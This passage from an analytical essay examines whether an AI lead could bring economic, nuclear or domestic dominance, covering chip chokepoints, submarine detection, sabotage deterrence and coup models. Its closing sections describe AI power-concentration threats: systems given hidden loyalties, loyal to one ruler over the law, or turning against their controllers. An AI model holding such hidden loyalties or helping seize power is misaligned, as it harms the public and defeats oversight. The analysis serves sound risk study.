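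The gap between open and closed models also differs from the gap between two countries. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of all percentage market shares. The index reaches 10,000 when one participant holds the whole market, and American regulators treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Frontier model production scored around 490 by developer in 2025, equivalent to about 20 companies of equal size. It scored about 5,500 by country in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models.

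The lead can therefore pass from one company to another while staying in the same country. Frequent changes of leader make it harder for any one company to dominate, but if all the leading companies are in one country, these changes are weak evidence about whether that country could dominate.

China is ahead of the United States on some measures of AI activity. Of the 164 frontier models that Akimitsu counted for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones released 68. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of use on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily among many developers' models. Because switching is so easy there, China's share is probably lower elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that China received nearly 70% of the world's AI patents in 2024–2025, but cautions that the volume of patents isn't the same as their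 impact.

Catching up in AI models may not be enough to prevent lasting economic dominance. In a shorter essay also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND report's author argues that efficient models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, can close the gap in capability without closing those in deployment and infrastructure. But those gaps may be narrowing too. According to BCG's research arm, the BCG Henderson Institute (2026), the United States has kept its overall lead through talent and investment, while China has continued to catch up in computing power and is concentrating on adopting AI quickly across its economy.

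### Does AI speed up its own development?

Whether λx is positive matters more in the simulations than any other factor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual argument that AI will speed up research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total mental work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does as much research as people, total research effort should start growing far faster, perhaps fast enough to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less.

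This argument is about research worldwide, so it doesn't show that the leader pulls further ahead of its followers. A company could hand much of its research to AI and gain no advantage if its rivals did the same. λx is positive only if the technology gap itself makes the leader improve faster than the follower.

Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader, and AI makes research four times as fast for anyone who reaches a certain level of capability. In the four months before the follower reaches that level, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 16 months at the old pace. Once the follower speeds up too, it is still four months behind, but the gap in capability is four times as large. If each new level sped up research further, that gap would keep growing while the lag stayed at four months.

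Followers' lag in months is therefore a poor warning sign, and the gap in capability is a better one. The two Epoch AI estimates don't show the pattern in the example. The gap went from 7 points with a three-month lag to 8 points with a four-month lag, so each month of lag corresponded to slightly fewer points. This is weak evidence against an explosion already being under way, because the figures are rounded averages, an index point may not represent the same amount of progress at every level, and the comparison omits models that companies use internally before release.

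Past growth can't settle the question either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that computing power in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better methods reduced the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Larger budgets and more human researchers could produce both trends without AI helping to improve AI. Better evidence would come from comparing research teams with similar staff and computing power but different access to AI, and checking whether the advantage of teams with better access grows with each generation of models.

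### Who controls the chips?

Even an AI that is very good at research needs chips to run, and chip supply is much more concentrated than model supply. The table gives Akimitsu's estimates for the main steps, as of July 2026.

| Step | Largest share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one company) | 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
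| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
| Production of gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Taiwan also makes 92% of the most advanced chips, and a single company supplies about 86% of the processors that run AI. Whoever can block one of these steps can hold back everyone who depends on it. Blocking a step is the main practical way for a leader to stop its technology from spreading, and the United States and its allies already had export controls on AI chips when Davidson wrote his essay. If the BCG Henderson Institute is right that China has kept narrowing the gap in computing power, those controls have at most slowed China down.

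Followers can use export controls too. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. The price hardly matters, because gallium makes up a tiny part of a chip's cost. If it accounted for 0.1% of the cost, a tenfold price rise would make the chip less than 1% more expensive. Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing the supply altogether. A follower with this kind of control could attempt the denial policy in the RAND simulations, although the leader could retaliate with its own controls.

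Such control may not last. Akimitsu finds that gallium production is concentrated in China because China built the refineries, although other countries also have the raw material, a by-product of common aluminium ores. They could build refineries too. Replacing ASML or TSMC would be much harder, because a rival would have to rediscover techniques that took those companies decades to develop.

Electricity also limits the leader. A new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid. Akimitsu cites projections that data centres will use between 6.7% and 12% of American electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. Clancy and Naugle (2026) hypothesise in *AI Sovereignty* that a country's AI capacity grows quickly at first, then levels off as it runs short of chips, power, water or skilled workers, unless it can get them from abroad. They have not yet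 tested this with data.

The time needed to build chip factories and data centres gives followers some protection from a sudden economic takeover. Sytsma cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. If these estimates hold, a leader will need years to turn income into much more hardware, and rivals can see the construction as it happens. But the estimates come from projects that people planned and built. A leader whose AI could design and run robotic construction might build faster, and it would do so first in its own country.

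## Could a lead in AI defeat a nuclear-armed rival?

The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't force Russia to give up territory or change its government, because Russia could respond with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, two American security analysts, made this comparison in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A lead in AI might widen such gaps in wealth and still leave the rival's nuclear weapons intact. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the country ahead in AI would have to disarm it before it could retaliate.

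The models of conquest and tribute are a poor fit for war with a nuclear-armed rival. In most of them, war destroys a fixed share of wealth whichever side wins, but a nuclear power that is certain to lose can still destroy the winner's cities.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether the first project to build an AI far more capable than people could take over the world. He compares the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it with the leader's head start over the second project. If the change takes weeks and the second project is months behind, the leader completes it while its nearest rival still has ordinary technology. The leader could then use its AI to design weapons, break into computer systems and stop the rival from catching up. If the change takes decades, rivals have time to copy the leader's advances.

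Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that the leader doesn't need a sudden jump, because even a lead of a few months means a large gap in technology when research is fast. Whether that gap is enough to defeat a rival depends on the weapons the rival already has. A rival with outdated tanks may lose badly, but one with old nuclear missiles can still destroy a city if a missile reaches it.

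Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, defines decisive strategic advantage as a state's ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. This is narrower than Bostrom's world domination, since a state that had disarmed all the others would still have to govern them or make them obey. The definition is also very hard to meet, because nine countries have nuclear weapons and some have promised to defend each other.

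### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test is the period from 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. According to declassified American figures, the stockpile was 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. A team of specialists needed about two days to assemble each early bomb, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. Each bomb was far more effective than anything it replaced, but for most of the period the United States had too few to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union.

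In May 1949, an American military committee estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. But the committee didn't expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

The United States had other reasons for restraint. Americans had just fought a long war and wanted their soldiers home, and few would have supported an unprovoked attack on a recent ally. The government also thought it had more time, because its intelligence services considered 1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. Soviet leaders did not act as though the United States dominated them. They blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and the United States responded by flying in supplies.

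The United States proposed in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to give up its own programme first and trust the Americans' promise to give up their bombs later.

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a lead in a revolutionary weapon doesn't automatically bring domination. It is weaker evidence of what a government would do with a larger lead. Pimpale notes that the United States could probably also have disarmed the Soviet Union for a brief period in the 1950s. It had many more bombs by then and still didn't attack, so a shortage of weapons can't fully explain its restraint. But this is evidence from one government in one rivalry, and a government with fewer scruples might have acted differently. An AI leader might also be able to build new weapons much faster than the United States could make bombs in the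 1940s.

### How many warheads have to survive?

A country has second-strike capability if it can still inflict unacceptable damage after a surprise nuclear attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to take it away. An attacker can destroy all the weapons before launch, cut the communications that carry the order to fire them, or shoot down the missiles in flight. An attacker can also combine these methods, so none has to work perfectly by itself.

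The table uses an invented arsenal of 300 warheads. For example, if an attack destroys 95% of them, 15 survive. If missile defences then stop 80% of those, 3 get through on average.

| Destroyed before launch | Intercepted in flight | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 3 | 95% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 99% | 80% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 26% |
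| 99.9% | 90% | 0.03 | 3% |

The last column assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'. That isn't true of warheads on the same submarine, which can carry up to 200. Suppose 100 of the 300 warheads are on one submarine, the attacker has a 3% chance of missing it, and all the other warheads are sure to be destroyed. With 90% interception, the average number of warheads that get through is still 0.3, but there is a 97% chance that none do and a 3% chance that about ten do.

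The risk an attacker should accept depends on what it could gain. Suppose a leader has 70 of 100 units of wealth and could take the other 30 by disarming its rival, but any retaliation would cost it 60. On average, it gains by attacking if the chance of retaliation is below 50%. A leader with 90 units could gain only 10, so the chance would have to be below about 17%. At 26%, only the first leader would attack. Real governments probably fear losing a city more than these averages imply, which makes deterrence stronger.

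A government would also have to trust its estimate that an attack would succeed. Nobody can rehearse an attack on every enemy submarine at once, and testing malicious software on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a war. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon.

As long as retaliation remains possible, the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on wealth or weaponry than on which side will take the greater risk. Winter-Levy calls this a "balance of nerves". It favours the weaker side when the dispute is over what that side cares about most, such as its territory or the survival of its government. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them have no such protection, so a leader in AI might dominate them long before it could challenge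 a nuclear power.

### Could AI find the submarines?

Submarines are the hardest part of most large arsenals to destroy. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where seawater blocks radar and background noise covers the little sound they make. They are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed argument that AI could expose submarines. Pimpale expects AI to make satellites and underwater drones cheap enough to use in huge numbers by the mid-2030s. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect a moving submarine's surface wake. Laser satellites might find even a stationary submarine up to 200 metres deep in clear weather. Since both would detect a submarine only some of the time, underwater drones would have to follow it. A 2025 article from City St George's,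 a university in London, also suggested that the oceans might become transparent to sensors by the 2030s.

The strongest opposing evidence comes from *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), which studies the technologies proposed for detecting missile submarines. Sanchez found that only one of them, using AI to process sounds picked up by passive sonar, can improve detection, and that its gains are gradual. He considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. This contradicts Pimpale's hopes for satellites.

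*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) gives two reasons to expect submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. First, no algorithm can eliminate the trade-off between missing submarines and raising false alarms. Suppose satellites divide the ocean into a million patches, ten of which contain a submarine. A detector that finds 99% of submarines and raises a false alarm in one empty patch in a thousand will flag about ten submarines and a thousand empty patches. Second, defenders can make this trade-off worse with decoys and jamming.

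Stefanick's second reason is that new sensors and drones are easier to use near home. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in protected waters close to their own coasts, where the same technology can help them detect American forces hunting those submarines. The United States instead relies on access to the open ocean.

Even an attacker that is very good at finding submarines may fail to destroy them all. If ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each, it has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. If its chance against each is 99%, its chance of destroying all ten is 90%.

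History suggests that submarines aren't equally safe everywhere, though. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American efforts to track submarines and mobile missiles succeeded far more than most analysts believe. For part of the Cold War, Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the American navy could start tracking them. China's current submarines have a similar weakness. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that they are much noisier than American and Russian ones, and that their missiles can't reach most of the United States from protected waters.

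The disagreement about submarines is partly about how fast science will move. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that from 2030 AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, navies would have a century's worth of progress, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. At that speed, Stefanick's 20 years would take two. But faster research wouldn't make seawater transparent to radar, so how much it helped navies find submarines would depend on whether the obstacle is a shortage of ideas or a physical limit.

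Defenders also need time to respond, and they can't replace a submarine fleet quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first Columbia-class submarine will take about 11 years to build and that the class should serve until late in the century. The paper still concludes that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of an arms race.

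### Mobile launchers, missile defence and command networks

Russia and China also keep nuclear missiles on large trucks. Finding them is probably a better task for AI, since satellites already collect more images than human analysts can examine, and there are plenty of parade photos to train it on. An attacker needs fewer warheads to destroy a truck if it can narrow down the truck's location.

However, even a country without good AI can take simple countermeasures. It can cover roads with netting, build decoy trucks, hide launchers in tunnels or drive them faster.

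Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 shows how far a modern search for missile launchers can get. CSIS reports that Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force, after years of intelligence work. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves and only tens in the later ones. By that count, about 240 launchers survived. The attack was still a success because Iran's missiles were conventional, but leaving that many launchers would have been a disaster if the missiles had been nuclear.

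China may be more exposed than its growing arsenal suggests. CSIS used an existing model of mobile missiles to calculate how much of that arsenal would survive an American nuclear attack in the 2030s. Even if China had put its forces on high alert, at most 22 mobile launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads would survive. China would also lose almost all its missiles in fixed silos unless it fired them before the attack arrived.

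The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired all 44 at 30 incoming warheads and China used no decoys, about ten would get through. CSIS says such an attack on China would also use up too many American warheads while Russia's arsenal was still intact. CSIS also attributes China's vulnerability to China's own choices about what to build, so the finding can't be extended to every nuclear power.

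Better missile defences are very expensive. Winter-Levy mentions discussion of a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. Interceptors have less than 30 minutes to find and hit warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on those decoys, which rivals have good reason to hide or falsify. A country facing a perfect missile shield could still attack by other means, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing.

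Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks on command networks are the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess. They might delay retaliation long enough for other attacks to succeed. But the American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Retaliation may not require a surviving government. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed.

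### What does it cost to keep a deterrent?

Pimpale argues that earlier plans to disarm a nuclear rival failed because they were too expensive, not because they were physically impossible. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can afford to build more of them. If AI cuts the cost of stopping it to $100,000, defence becomes cheaper than building missiles.

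This ratio determines how large a gap in wealth a weaker country can survive. Suppose the leader spends 1% of its income on neutralising its rival's arsenal. The table shows how much of its own income the rival must spend to keep up.

| Leader's cost to neutralise $1 of weapons | Leader 15 times as rich | Leader 100 times as rich |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.5% | 10% |
| $1 | 15% | 100% |
| $0.10 | 150% | 1,000% |

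At $10 to $1, a country could keep its deterrent even if its rival's income were a hundred times larger, the gap treated as overwhelming in Sytsma's simulations. At 10 cents to $1, it couldn't do so even at today's income gap between the United States and Russia. The table somewhat understates the weaker country's chances, because only a few of that country's weapons need to survive.

Pimpale thinks AI could cut the leader's costs about tenfold by automating engineering and office work. His evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration and sales. But even if all of that became free, production would still cost 31% to 51% of what the companies spend today, so total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold cut would also require production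 to become about 70% to 80% cheaper. Pimpale expects some of this saving because much of the price of specialised parts also covers engineering, but assuming such a large fall in production costs goes much further than assuming that AI can automate desk work.

He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, which is reasonable if the leader keeps its AI to itself. But if the rival gets similar AI a few months later, its missiles and decoys become cheaper too, and the ratio may not change much. Pimpale puts America's current lead over China at about seven months and says it could easily reverse. But he estimates that building the means to disarm a rival would take two to five years after reaching a sufficient lead.

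An attacker that needed to build tens of thousands of satellites and interceptors would struggle to hide them. Pimpale suggests it could disguise some as civilian projects and attack without warning in peacetime, when most of its rival's mobile launchers are in their garages. It could instead build openly and hope that its rival surrenders without a war, but this would give the rival more time to prepare.

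### Cheap drones and expensive targets

New technology can also help the weaker side. Ukraine spent 18 months secretly preparing Operation Spider Web, in which small drones took off from cargo trucks inside Russia. They hit about 40 aircraft, including strategic bombers that Russia will struggle to replace. CSIS cites experts who think Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70% of the strategic bombers Russia had ready to fly.

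AI of this kind doesn't need a leading laboratory. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, report that Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These military models run on small computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of a leading AI chip. Gupta and Reddie conclude that restricting access to the most powerful chips won't stop a country's adversaries from getting useful military AI.

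Cheap drones help the weaker side when they can destroy expensive weapons. A low price alone isn't enough, because the richer side can still buy more drones. Suppose a drone costs $2,000 and nine out of ten miss. Each hit then costs $20,000 on average, and if it destroys a $2 million vehicle, the attacker spends one dollar for every hundred dollars of damage. A country with far less money can keep fighting on those terms until its enemy finds a cheaper defence or stops sending such vehicles.

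Ukraine's success also shows that a country without nuclear weapons can damage the arsenal of one that has them. But the bombers were unprotected and in known locations, so they were much easier to hit than submarines. Drones may therefore help a country resist conquest without helping an attacker eliminate its nuclear arsenal.

### How fear of a breakthrough could start a war

A rival may react to a breakthrough that hasn't happened. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the mere impression that an adversary can locate nuclear weapons could undermine deterrence. Pimpale expects a country that fears losing its deterrent to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on firing as soon as it detects an attack. Each of these makes a surprise attack less useful, but false alarms become more dangerous.

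A nuclear-armed country facing a rival with a lead in AI might let computers decide whether to launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch would appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union built a system designed to trigger retaliation if its leaders had been killed. Several nuclear powers have said they will not hand such decisions to AI, but others may not do the same.

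A country that expects to become defenceless also has a reason to act while it can still do harm, as in Powell's models of shifting power. Its first target might be the rival's AI rather than the rival's territory.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that this threat could keep the peace. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, they would sabotage the project. Each state knows this, so none would try. The possible attacks range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre.

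The authors suggest making this more stable by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, placing data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, explains that starting with small, secret attacks gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the saboteur find out whether these attacks are enough.

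Detection may be the plan's weakest point. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that it is harder than the plan's authors acknowledge. Unlike a missile test, which is visible from space, a better training method may leave no outward sign. Pruet and colleagues think important discoveries made in a small data centre might be essentially impossible to see from outside. A state might therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project.

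Pimpale points out that sabotage works only if it happens before the leader has its AI. But the earlier it happens, the harder it is to know whether the project is dangerous. In an invented example, a rival's dominance would do a state 100 units of harm, and sabotage has a 30% chance of starting a war that would do it 60 units of harm. The expected harm from sabotage is therefore 18 units.

| Stage of the project | Chance it would bring dominance | Chance that sabotage stops it | Expected loss avoided |
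|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 80% | 16 |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| Late | 80% | 20% | 16 |

Sabotage is worthwhile for the rival only in the middle stage. If the leader spreads its computers over many protected sites and reduces the chance of success in that stage to 30%, the loss the rival avoids falls to 15, and sabotage is not worthwhile at any stage. The same is true if the loss from war would be 100 instead of 60. A leader that understands this can ignore the threat of sabotage.

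The attacks most likely to work are also the most likely to start a war. Pimpale puts direct strikes on data centres and researchers in this category. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts that the arrangement would provide the kind of stability that nuclear weapons do. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to stop a research project whose importance the two sides may judge differently.

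*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply in AI Frontiers defending the proposal, argues that states would have strong reasons to threaten sabotage even without it, because the tension comes from building superintelligence and not from a doctrine for responding to it. This answers the complaint that the proposal creates the danger, but it doesn't make secret projects easier to detect or late sabotage more effective.

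Pruet and colleagues argue that the incentive to attack depends on how suddenly the benefits of AI arrive. A state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits come gradually, but it has a stronger reason to attack first if a small lead can suddenly become decisive. Believing that there is still time to respond can therefore help keep the peace, even if nobody can detect a rival's progress perfectly.

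### Who would control the advantage?

Pruet and colleagues also describe how extra computing power could produce a sudden military advantage without any new weapon. Suppose a move looks good for the next five decisions but turns out to be a trap at the sixth. A side whose AI can plan only five steps ahead will fall into it, while one that can plan six steps ahead can set such traps safely. A small difference in planning could therefore have a large effect. This works best in games with clear rules, whereas war also involves missing information and people carrying out orders badly.

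OpenAI employees wrote the paper, and the company benefits if governments come to see computing power as essential to national strength and AI companies as necessary partners. They acknowledge deep uncertainty and cite researchers who doubt that AI will speed up science much. They also quote former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, who thinks the military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb the technology. A country with the best AI may gain little if its forces take ten years to adopt it.

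Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a world with two leading AI powers. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the world's large AI chip clusters, and China had 15%. But American companies control most of the US share. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the government budgeted about $3.3 billion for non-military AI research in 2025.

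Segal warns that companies with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or design new weapons to seize power, but he doesn't explain how they would overcome a government that controls the army and the nuclear arsenal. A company has no second-strike capability, and its data centres and staff are within reach of the police. The American government has already used some of its power over AI companies. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its model in operations in Iran.

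## Could automated force free a ruler from needing other people?

Most of the models treat an actor's force as something it owns and can use at will. Real rulers have had to persuade soldiers to fight, officials to collect taxes and everyone else to keep working, and any of them could refuse. If machines did these jobs, one person might hold all the force in a country without needing anyone's consent. How much difference this would make depends on how much the need for consent has restrained rulers.

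### An army strong enough to depose its ruler

An army that can defeat a ruler's enemies can often defeat the ruler as well. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Coups caused more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015).

In their model, a ruler appoints a general and gives him an army of strength A, which is the general's competence times his resources. The ruler's own guards have strength 1. An enemy of strength T will attack later, whoever is then in power. The ratio form with m = 1 gives the chance of winning each fight. The general gets b if he stays loyal and beats the enemy, 1 if he seizes power and then beats the enemy, and nothing if he loses a fight. A coup also costs him c. He can therefore expect

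loyalty: b·A/(A + T)

coup: A/(A + 1) · A/(A + T) − c

The table uses the same values as the paper's plots, b = 0.25 and c = 0.3, for an army four times as strong as the guards.

| Strength of the enemy | General's expected gain from loyalty | From a coup | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.23 | Coup |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | Loyalty |
| 8 | 0.08 | −0.03 | Loyalty |

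A dangerous enemy makes a general more loyal to the ruler because he would still face that enemy after seizing power. After Mali's army overthrew the president in 2012, for example, the new rulers still had to deal with the Tuareg rebellion. This argument contradicts the usual view that coups become more likely when a threat forces a ruler to build a large army.

A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always avoid a coup by keeping the army small enough, though this may leave him with a weaker defence than he would like. With these values, the strongest army that stays loyal has a strength of 2.2 against an enemy of strength 1, and 4.5 against an enemy of strength 4.

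The dilemma returns if the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. Suppose the ruler expects an enemy of strength 4 and builds an army of strength 4. If the enemy's strength is really 1, the general attempts a coup and has an 80% chance of overthrowing the ruler. If the ruler instead plans for an enemy of strength 1, he builds an army of 2.2. Against an enemy of 4, that army wins only 35% of the time, compared with 50% for an army of 4.

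A ruler who shares the benefits of power can safely keep a larger army. If b rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the strongest army that stays loyal against an enemy of strength 1 grows from 2.2 to 5.8. Rulers often share these benefits by choosing officers from groups that already do well under the regime, as apartheid South Africa did when it reserved combat roles for whites. A ruler who needs guards must therefore keep at least some people content, though they may be a small minority who help him oppress everyone else.

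An army can betray a ruler by declining to stop an uprising as well as by staging a coup, as Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. A competent army often survives a change of regime, so it may have little reason to save the ruler. Some regimes do keep their armies loyal for a long time. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine attribute the durability of regimes founded by rebels to power-sharing between leaders and commanders who had learned to trust each other during the fighting.

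McMahon and Slantchev treat the general as a single actor, deliberately leaving out how he persuades other officers to join a plot and how he keeps it secret. These problems protect rulers from coups, but they also make it difficult for a ruler to organise his own seizure of power.

### Coalitions and what their leaders know

Early rulers needed allies even to gain power. *The Emergence of Government as Organized Violence-Cum-Robbery* (Teulings, van Bavel and Van Besouw, 2024) models the shift from tribes to chiefdoms among people who start out equally able to produce and fight. In the model, hierarchy can emerge only if some of them form a coalition. Within the coalition, power depends more on monopolising information than on the capacity for violence.

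An invented example suggests why information might matter so much. Ten warriors, each at least as strong as their leader, could easily remove him together, but each will join a plot only if he expects the others to join. If all ten report to the leader and seldom talk to each other, he learns who is unhappy before the others do and can buy off or punish one man at a time.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler is in danger because his guards have better information than he does. Automated surveillance could give the ruler that advantage, even if people still did all the fighting. He might then need fewer concessions to keep his officers loyal, because he would know which of them to fear.

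### How much protection does possible refusal give?

Suppose a ruler gives an illegal order that needs the cooperation of a group of people. Each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop the plan. The chance that nobody refuses rises sharply as the group gets smaller, from 0.004% with 1,000 people to 37% with 100 and 90% with 10.

These figures depend on the assumptions behind them. In the third column of the table, the plan survives if up to 2% of the participants refuse. In the last column, the plan again needs everyone, but people's loyalty rises and falls together. Half the time the whole group is devoted to the ruler and nobody refuses, and half the time each person has a 2% chance of refusing, so the average chance of refusal is still 1%.

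| People needed | Nobody refuses | At most 2% refuse | Nobody refuses, with a shared mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% | Over 99% | 50% |
| 100 | 37% | 92% | 57% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 91% |

A ruler's reliance on many people protects the public well only if most of those people are indispensable. Most armies, for example, can keep going after losing 2% of their soldiers. When the ruler can replace the few who refuse, a large group is slightly safer for him than a small one, because the share who will refuse is more predictable.

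In practice, soldiers' decisions to obey or refuse are correlated, which can help either side. Soldiers share training, propaganda and fear of punishment, and a ruler can choose units he trusts, so they may all obey. But refusal can also spread, because a soldier who sees his neighbour lower his rifle learns that he isn't alone. Among 1,000 people, at least one is almost certain to refuse, and if the first refusal leads 20 others to refuse, a plan that can survive losing only 2% of them fails. Rulers try to stop people from learning that others share their doubts, which suggests that they take this danger seriously.

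### How AI could remove the need for consent

Large undertakings have always required convincing many people that the work was at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that a small group with a large AI workforce could carry out such undertakings without convincing anyone, and that these might include seizing control of a government.

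The argument doesn't require AI to win a war against a loyal army. A few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. If a large part of a country's forces were automated, whoever controlled those systems might be able to do the same with hardly any human support. 80,000 Hours describes several ways in which someone could come to control them:

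- The systems might be openly loyal to one person, such as a head of state, instead of to the law.
- Someone with access to their development might give them a hidden loyalty, which later systems could inherit.
- One group might have exclusive access to AI so much better than everyone else's that it could take over other people's systems or outmanoeuvre their owners.

A ruler who depended on machines might also need less from the rest of the population. Stead and Hobbs distinguish two changes that AI could bring. It could displace the ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who can remove a leader. It could also make ordinary people redundant as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which would take away their bargaining power.

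The earlier example of a ruler's promise shows how the second change would work. Subjects produced 100 units a year and cut production to 20 if the ruler robbed them, so a ruler with a δ of 0.9 could credibly promise to leave them 72 of those units. Suppose machines make half of the 100 units and keep working whatever he does. He then loses half as much future income by breaking his promise, so the most he can credibly promise his subjects falls to 36. If machines make nine tenths, it falls to 7.2.

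People wouldn't necessarily become poorer. If machines added 900 units to the 100 that people already made, subjects could still secure 72 units, because they could withhold the same amount of work as before. They would lose if machines took over their jobs and their labour became worth less. A rich ruler might choose to be generous, but his subjects couldn't force him to be.

Automation would probably make such a regime harder to reverse. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would have little effect if machines did the work and the fighting, and that AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after his death. Much of this depends on very capable AI that doesn't yet exist. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated only by 2116. Such different answers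 to similar questions suggest that neither date is reliable. Seizing power wouldn't require complete automation, though, because machines would only have to replace enough of the people who could prevent it by refusing to cooperate.

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but it is unclear how much this is because plotters need soldiers' consent. Courts, elections, the press and public opinion also deter plotters, partly because soldiers and officials take them seriously. An automated force might remove several of these protections at once.

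### Machines as guardians

Automation would change the guardianship dilemma but might not end it. A ruler would not have to share the spoils with machines that do exactly what he wants, so in McMahon and Slantchev's terms he could make his army as strong as he liked. But he would have to know that it would obey him. Developers, and anyone who can alter the systems, may know more about this than he does, which would make them his new guardians.

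The AI systems might also turn against a ruler. 80,000 Hours suggests that fear of this could deter people from using AI to seize power. The fear should be especially strong for someone whose plan most people oppose, since he could ask few of them to monitor the systems and would have to trust the AI with little ability to check it.

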